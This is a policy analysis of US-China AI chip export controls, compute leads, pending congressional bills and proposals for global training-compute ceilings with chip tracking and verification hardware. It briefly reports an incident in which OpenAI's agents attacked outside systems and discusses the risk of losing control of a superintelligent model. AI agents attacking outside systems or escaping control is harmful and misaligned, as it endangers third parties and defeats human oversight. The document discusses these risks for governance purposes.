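Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. This makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. If the American laboratory started five months ahead, its lead would grow to about 16 months after a year, because it would have done almost 23 months of research at the Chinese laboratory's speed while the Chinese laboratory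 did 12.

This assumes that the Chinese laboratory learns nothing from the American one. If it can copy each new method within six months, the lead in methods can't grow much beyond six months, however fast the American laboratory works. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secrets. A lasting lead would therefore need much better security at American companies as well as more chips.

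In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a lead in AI matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. A country can lead in benchmark scores but trail in robotics, manufacturing or military organisation. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

Bauschard asks for a specific advantage, and Anthropic's best example is its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month in 2026 than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could find flaws in a rival's systems before anyone fixed them, but this advantage fades as defenders get similar tools. A lead of a few months could be dangerous in cyber operations and make almost no difference in shipbuilding.

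### The case for loosening if superintelligence is far off

The Brookings Institution commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption. If superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) were only a few years away, delaying China might be worth almost any commercial cost. If it isn't near, export controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers.

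Defenders of the controls accept much of this reasoning. Brookings cites an article by Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who say that policy depends on whether AI progress speeds up or levels off. If superintelligence is achievable, they would tighten controls at every stage of chip production.

Brookings argued in February 2026 that AI progress had levelled off, but the American models of November 2026 have shown that to be wrong. Fast progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, though, so it doesn't refute the conditional argument that the case for selling chips gets stronger as the value of a head start falls.

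A planner who can't tell how much a head start matters should consider which mistake would be easier to correct. Washington can license more chips later if the lead turns out to matter little, but it can't recall chips already sold if the lead turns out to matter a lot. Waiting gives Huawei more time without a strong competitor, but this helps Huawei less than it otherwise might because the company already has more orders than it can fill.

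### Can the United States slow down alone?

The value of a lead also depends on what the leader does with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had become convinced that AI was now accelerating its own development, and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems had alarmed him.

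Bauschard reports that Amodei doesn't think the United States can slow down by more than its lead over China. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and cut their pace in half while China's stays the same. Their lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China catches up after 14 months. If export controls also reduced China's pace by a quarter, the lead would shrink by only a quarter of a month each month and would last 28 months.

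This is why Amodei calls for both restraint at home and tougher controls abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement and describes his plan for cooperating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under this plan, Beijing would cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, which may explain its hostile response.

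Parrack thinks Amodei's limit is too strict because the main American advantage is in computing power, where he puts the ratio at nine to one. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research. The United States could match that half unit and have 8.5 of its nine units left to run AI for its economy and armed forces, 17 times as much as China would have left. On this view, the United States could lose its lead in models for a time and still run far more AI than China.

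However, a national total overstates what any one American company can do. If five companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice what China would have if it pooled everything. Parrack's argument also depends on the controls continuing to work, so although it is a reason to worry less about slowing down, it doesn't justify selling chips.

A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were about to build human-level AI. He argues that a lead Washington considers a safety margin could make Beijing think it has one last chance to act.

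### Does dependence give leverage?

China can become dependent on American chips only if it buys them. Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, apparently because it wants to avoid that dependence. This is the strongest evidence against Huang's position. But Chinese companies want American chips, as the prices they pay smugglers show, so Beijing's policy hurts its own developers.

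Selling chips also gives Washington less leverage than renting them out. A company that owns an H200 can use it for years, whatever the United States decides later, while one that rents can lose access when its contract ends, or sooner if the government orders the supplier to stop. Within days of the November rule, Tencent and Alibaba warned of slower progress, which suggests that they did depend on foreign data centres.

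The power to do harm isn't always useful in a negotiation. Washington used the rule to restrict China's compute and did not offer to drop it in return for anything. Each time the United States cuts off a supply, Chinese companies have more reason not to rely on that supply again. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* had already described American policy as resting on unproven assumptions, including the belief that Washington could lock in global dependence and set conditions on access to compute.

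Dependence could still slow Huawei's software and earn money for American companies. The evidence that it would change Beijing's behaviour is weak.

### Two scenarios for 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared two policies by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its managed-access scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In its strict-enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

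| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold, up from 6-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Both policies assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rental. That may be why the 2027 gap under managed access is slightly wider than the sixfold gap at the start of strict enforcement. The managed-access gap then narrows as Chinese companies rent more from American providers, ending at fivefold or threefold depending on China's own chip production.

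Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2027 depends mainly on Chinese companies' access to foreign chips. Raising the gap from six to 12 requires halving the compute available to those companies. By 2030, Chinese production matters most, because Chinese companies have few other sources of chips left.

If the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030, China has about 20, 33, 6 and 20 units in the four results. Managed access adds about 14 units whether or not Chinese chipmaking grows fast, and fast growth adds about the same. Controls on rental and controls on chipmaking machines therefore look roughly equally important by 2030. This comparison is approximate because Rhodium Group rounds its ratios and the American total might differ between the scenarios. Chips that Chinese companies rented inside the United States would also count toward both countries' totals.

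Under the lag formula given earlier, if compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, then threefold, fivefold, 12-fold and 17-fold gaps would leave models about five, eight, 12 and 14 months behind. A lag of 24 months, the top of Anthropic's range, would take a 144-fold gap. Strict enforcement alone could plausibly produce a lag at the bottom of that range, but reaching the top would also require American companies to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. The lag would also be longer if the gap kept widening.

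Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course is more likely than either policy in full, because Washington fears retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls. China would keep pursuing self-reliance anyway.

### The bills before Congress

Four bills would tighten the controls:

| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months | In the negotiated defence bill |
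| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking machines, including a ban on sending ASML's immersion DUV machines to China | In the negotiated defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations | In the negotiated defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Brings the remote use of chips under export control law | Still pending |

None of these controls is law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. On December 8 negotiators released a combined text, which goes to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress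 is on track to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support.

The annual defence bill is a useful way to pass chip legislation because Congress passes one every year. Techkoll reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three chip bills. It also reports fears that lawmakers will tie the defence bill to a temporary budget measure, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for leaving the chip provisions out to avoid harming the American industry. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has asked Congress to pass all three bills.

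The bills would affect different parts of Rhodium Group's forecast. The AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act deal with legal sales and smuggling, which matter most over the next year or two. Location checks might have shown where Megaspeed's chips went, but they don't show who is renting a chip in Malaysia.

The MATCH Act targets China's own chip production, which has more influence on the gap in 2030. SMIC makes its best chips with immersion DUV machines, and Chinese toolmakers produce only a handful of their own. SMIC would keep its existing machines under a ban, so the effect would build slowly unless ASML and other suppliers also stopped maintaining them.

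On December 4, Nanos and colleagues listed the Remote Access Security Act among the measures still to come, but it isn't one of the three measures named in reports on the defence bill. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Without it, Chinese companies could still rent chips located in the United States, because the November rule doesn't cover those rentals.

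### Retaliation and lost sales

China can retaliate by withholding minerals. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Each side can therefore cut the other off from something it needs.

Beijing used this power in October 2025, when it announced broad new licence requirements for rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors and missiles. It suspended the requirements weeks later in a truce under which Washington also suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This is better evidence of usable leverage than anything the United States has gained from selling chips. China's advantage may shrink as other countries open mines and refineries. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act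 for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which reportedly contains the new chip controls, also has a section on multi-year purchases of minerals processed in the United States.

Lost sales are a smaller problem for now than critics suggest. Beijing, not Washington, blocked the sale of 600,000 H200s, which would have brought in about $20 billion at the $34,000 a chip that Megaspeed paid on average. The 25% tariff would have given the US government about $5 billion of that. Nvidia can also sell much of its output elsewhere while American developers are short of chips. The loss would be much greater if the shortage ended or if Chinese companies permanently stopped using Nvidia's software.

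### Costs for allies

The MATCH Act would put much of the burden on the Netherlands, because ASML would lose its Chinese sales of immersion machines. Techkoll reports that the defence bill also presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories. Japanese toolmakers would face the same pressure over their machines and maintenance contracts. If they refused, Chinese factories could keep much of their equipment running, and American companies would lose business without the restrictions having their full effect.

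TSMC has to turn away orders from Chinese designers. Taiwan also faces a larger risk, because it would be in the greatest danger if Beijing decided to act before an American lead became permanent.

Chip controls already burden South-East Asian countries. The November rule requires a licence for all advanced chips sent to four of them, so it can delay even projects with no Chinese customers. Malaysia is now building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Techkoll. Chatham House would expect this from a country that no longer wants to depend on either side.

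### Can Washington hold a steady policy?

Long-term planning requires consistency, and the United States has provided little. The Trump administration reversed itself on the H20, approved sales of the H200 and then, in November 2026, issued its toughest controls yet. According to Rhodium Group, it issued those controls days before Trump left to meet China's president, Xi Jinping.

Policy reversals weaken all three positions. Companies that are supposed to depend on American chips won't design their products around a supply that could disappear, and allies that give up sales to support a strict policy may later see Washington permit similar sales. Chatham House's layers need governments to maintain common rules for years. Chatham House calls the combination of a president who relaxes controls and a Congress that tightens them "the worst of both worlds".

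Putting the controls into law would make them harder to reverse, which is one reason McGuire supports the AI OVERWATCH Act. But if Congress passes it this month, its minimum 18-month restriction on Blackwell sales could expire in mid-2028, during the year Anthropic expects the lead to matter most.

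## Could control of chips still stop or slow dangerous AI everywhere?

Governments would need much tighter control of chips to stop dangerous AI everywhere than to hold back one rival. The United States can stay ahead of China as long as it has more computing power, even if smugglers get hundreds of thousands of chips into China. To prevent a dangerous capability, governments would have to ensure that nobody could develop it on unmonitored chips, and the number of chips needed to develop a given capability falls every year.

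### A ceiling on training

The best-known rules based on training compute don't limit how much compute developers can use. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations have to assess and reduce serious risks. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above its threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both relied on the companies' own figures, and Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

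Proposals for an actual ban on larger runs go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, examines a fuller regime. Under it, states would:

- ban training runs above a compute ceiling
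- move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres
- track chip production, so that new chips go only to those centres
- restrict research that would undermine the ceiling, such as work on more capable general-purpose AI or on training across scattered sites
- let other states verify all of this

Barnett asks whether governments could still use control of chips to stop or slow dangerous AI everywhere if they came to think the risks were too great. Companies could keep running existing models, because he assumes that none is "catastrophically dangerous". He uses the term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help develop one that could, or do either after being modified. His assumption may already be out of date. Amodei believes AI is now accelerating its own development, and if existing models help enough with that work, governments would have to monitor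 how people use them from the start.

Barnett's regime is based on a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which he wrote with Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored centre. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft allows.

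### Why a ban needs more than a lead

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Losing that many chips narrows the American lead without ending it. But just 1% of them, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, could do

6,600 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

which is twice a ceiling of 10^25. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's supply. Governments would have to find the chips already sold, even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

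A ban also has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Better training methods are also a bigger problem for a ban than for the leader in a race, who can use them too and stay ahead. They let people with fewer chips develop the forbidden capability, and under a ban nobody gains a lead to make up for that.

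### How quickly a ceiling goes out of date

Suppose governments set a ceiling of 10^25 operations because a dangerous capability takes slightly more than that. If the compute needed for it falls a-fold a year, it reaches 10^22 after

ln(10^25 / 10^22) / ln a = ln 1,000 / ln a years

Barnett uses a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table also gives the number of H100s that could do the training in 90 days.

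| Compute needed | H100s for 90 days | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10^23 | 32 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 6.3 | 3 | 1.7 |

The sixtyfold rate is probably too high under a successful ban, because there would be no stronger model to copy. A ceiling might also slow the improvement itself, if the MIT researchers are right that most past gains came from larger training runs.

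But the threefold rate is an average, and progress can come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. Another invention like that could make a ceiling obsolete before governments had time to lower it.

### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into watching the chips governments know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as ceilings fall. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre, and new advanced chips come from only a few factories, but a small cluster is hard to distinguish from many other things.

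A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In a test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

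Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. That is enough power to run 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much.

The lower proposed ceilings on training compute would be harder to enforce, because a satellite might miss a site large enough to exceed them. A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is 30 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which specify a ceiling, and two of those four set it at 10^27. Reaching that in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, which would be very hard to hide. But a ceiling that high would permit training runs far larger than most of those behind today's models.

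Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites smaller than 10 megawatts, since that figure comes from one public study. But a government could deliberately make a cluster harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Sales records help, because Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

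### Which failures could governments reverse?

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. These are the ones that bear most directly on chips:

| What goes wrong | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Governments can't find existing chips | Difficult to reverse |
| Governments can't track new production | Difficult |
| Owners defeat the monitoring of known chips | Reversible |
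| Developers can train models across many small sites | Difficult |
| Better algorithms cut the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| New approaches, or longer use of compute at inference, get round the ceiling | Almost impossible |
| Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases its weights | Almost impossible |
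| States refuse inspections | Reversible |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the pattern is plausible, because a government can seize a chip or change its position on inspections but cannot undo the publication of a method.

Developers could exploit the exemption for small clusters by training a model across many sites. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s could together do 10^24 operations in 90 days if they trained as efficiently as one large cluster. The chips would cost about $10 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Slow internet links make that efficiency hard to achieve, but Barnett cites a group that has already trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

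Inference scaling is another way round a limit on training. A model trained within the limit might become dangerous if its owner let it work on a problem for long enough. This is less of a threat if running the model that way takes thousands of chips, because those would already be in monitored centres.

Released weights are harder to deal with. Barnett puts the leading open models at about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, so such a model could just fit on a cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Keeping a dangerous model secret would not solve the problem, because developers make many copies during training and cannot prove to another country that they have deleted them all.

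### Restricting research or lowering the ceiling

Better methods could make a ceiling obsolete, so governments can try to slow the research that produces them. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them, protect whistleblowers and allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the ceiling last.

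Chip controls would do little to stop research on better algorithms. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer, which is half the number anyone could keep unmonitored. AI agents make enforcement harder still, since officials can't interview every copy of a model that does research. Restrictions might still work for a while against large companies, because their biggest experiments need monitored chips and their employees can report violations.

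Governments could also keep lowering the ceiling, but each reduction would bring more harmless work under inspection. Lowering the threshold for inspecting sites from 10 megawatts to 0.1 megawatts would multiply the number of data centres to check by between eight and 90. Scher and colleagues warn that, if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They doubt governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

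### Building verification into chips

Inspectors can already cut off a known data centre's power to prevent misuse, but this also stops anyone from running safe models there. Verification hardware is meant to let owners keep using their chips while proving they are obeying the rules.

Existing tools mostly show where a chip is. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies a chip's identity and location. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about 1% of the AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will have shipped in 2025 and 2026.

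CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends tracking chips with pings, backed by physical inspections. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. CSET considers the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and expects the system to produce useful leads. It also finds significant shortcomings, including that a chip that stays offline can't answer.

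The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

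Enforcing a training ceiling would also require knowing what the chips are being used to compute. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari cites programs that identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them. H100s already count their own operations, though Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

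Engineers have proposed stronger designs. One would spread 10,000 security circuits across a chip, each of which would block essential functions once the owner had used up a licensed number of operations. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip to check all instructions and data going in and out.

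Barnett, Scher and Abecassis found in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that most plans for a halt depend on immature technology. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If the companies started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today would by then take at most 2.4 × 10^22, which eight H100s could do in 90 days. Meters on new chips therefore can't keep a fixed limit on computation effective unless something also slows the improvement in methods.

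### Governing only the moving frontier

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that governments don't need to defend a fixed ceiling. Better methods also help the developers with the most chips, so their models should stay ahead of anything a small group can build. These developers could use their models to strengthen defences before weaker groups get the same capabilities. International rules would then have to cover only the most powerful models at any given time.

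This would be far less intrusive than the MIRI draft. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming chips and tolerate small amounts of unregistered computing power. They also suggest that countries that distrust each other could share the hardware if each bloc supplied its own security processor and the device locked when the two processors disagreed. They think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the chip's cost to 10%, which they consider bearable.

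How well this works depends on how much time defenders get. By the same arithmetic as for the ceiling, a criminal group limited to a thousandth of a leading developer's computing power would match the leader's current abilities in 20 months to six years. That could be long enough to fix most of the security flaws that a new model finds. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers however early defenders start.

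They also worry that developers could lose control of a superintelligent model. A head start for the strongest models offers no protection if the strongest model is itself the threat. Aarne and Petrie would address this with safety rules for the largest developers, who are the easiest to monitor. Their approach requires governments to know which rules would make a frontier model safe. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows that yet, so they would stop the development of models more capable than today's best.

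### Would rival governments agree?

Export controls can restrict China without its consent, but a worldwide ceiling would need China's agreement. Huawei's chips for 2026 equal about 880,000 H100s, enough to exceed any of the proposed ceilings if China used them together. To check compliance, other countries would need access to Chinese data centres and chip factories, and China would demand the same access to American ones. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Military data centres may be harder to open to inspectors, who could learn secrets about the models while counting the chips.

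The United States and China would both have to give something up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, forgo some benefits of AI and create powers that a government could abuse. The law professor Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. Export controls would then help restrain everyone, but only if Washington were willing to limit its own developers in return.

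In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Neither step limits training or gives inspectors access to chips.

In the meantime, Barnett recommends cheaper measures that would keep a ban possible. He wants governments to locate existing chips, fund monitoring hardware and keep chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He also wants small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips, because a few big data centres are easier to monitor. American policy towards China partly works against this. Since November 2026, Chinese companies have found it harder to rent chips in foreign data centres, where inspectors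 could count them. This may push more buyers towards smuggled chips, which leave no record.
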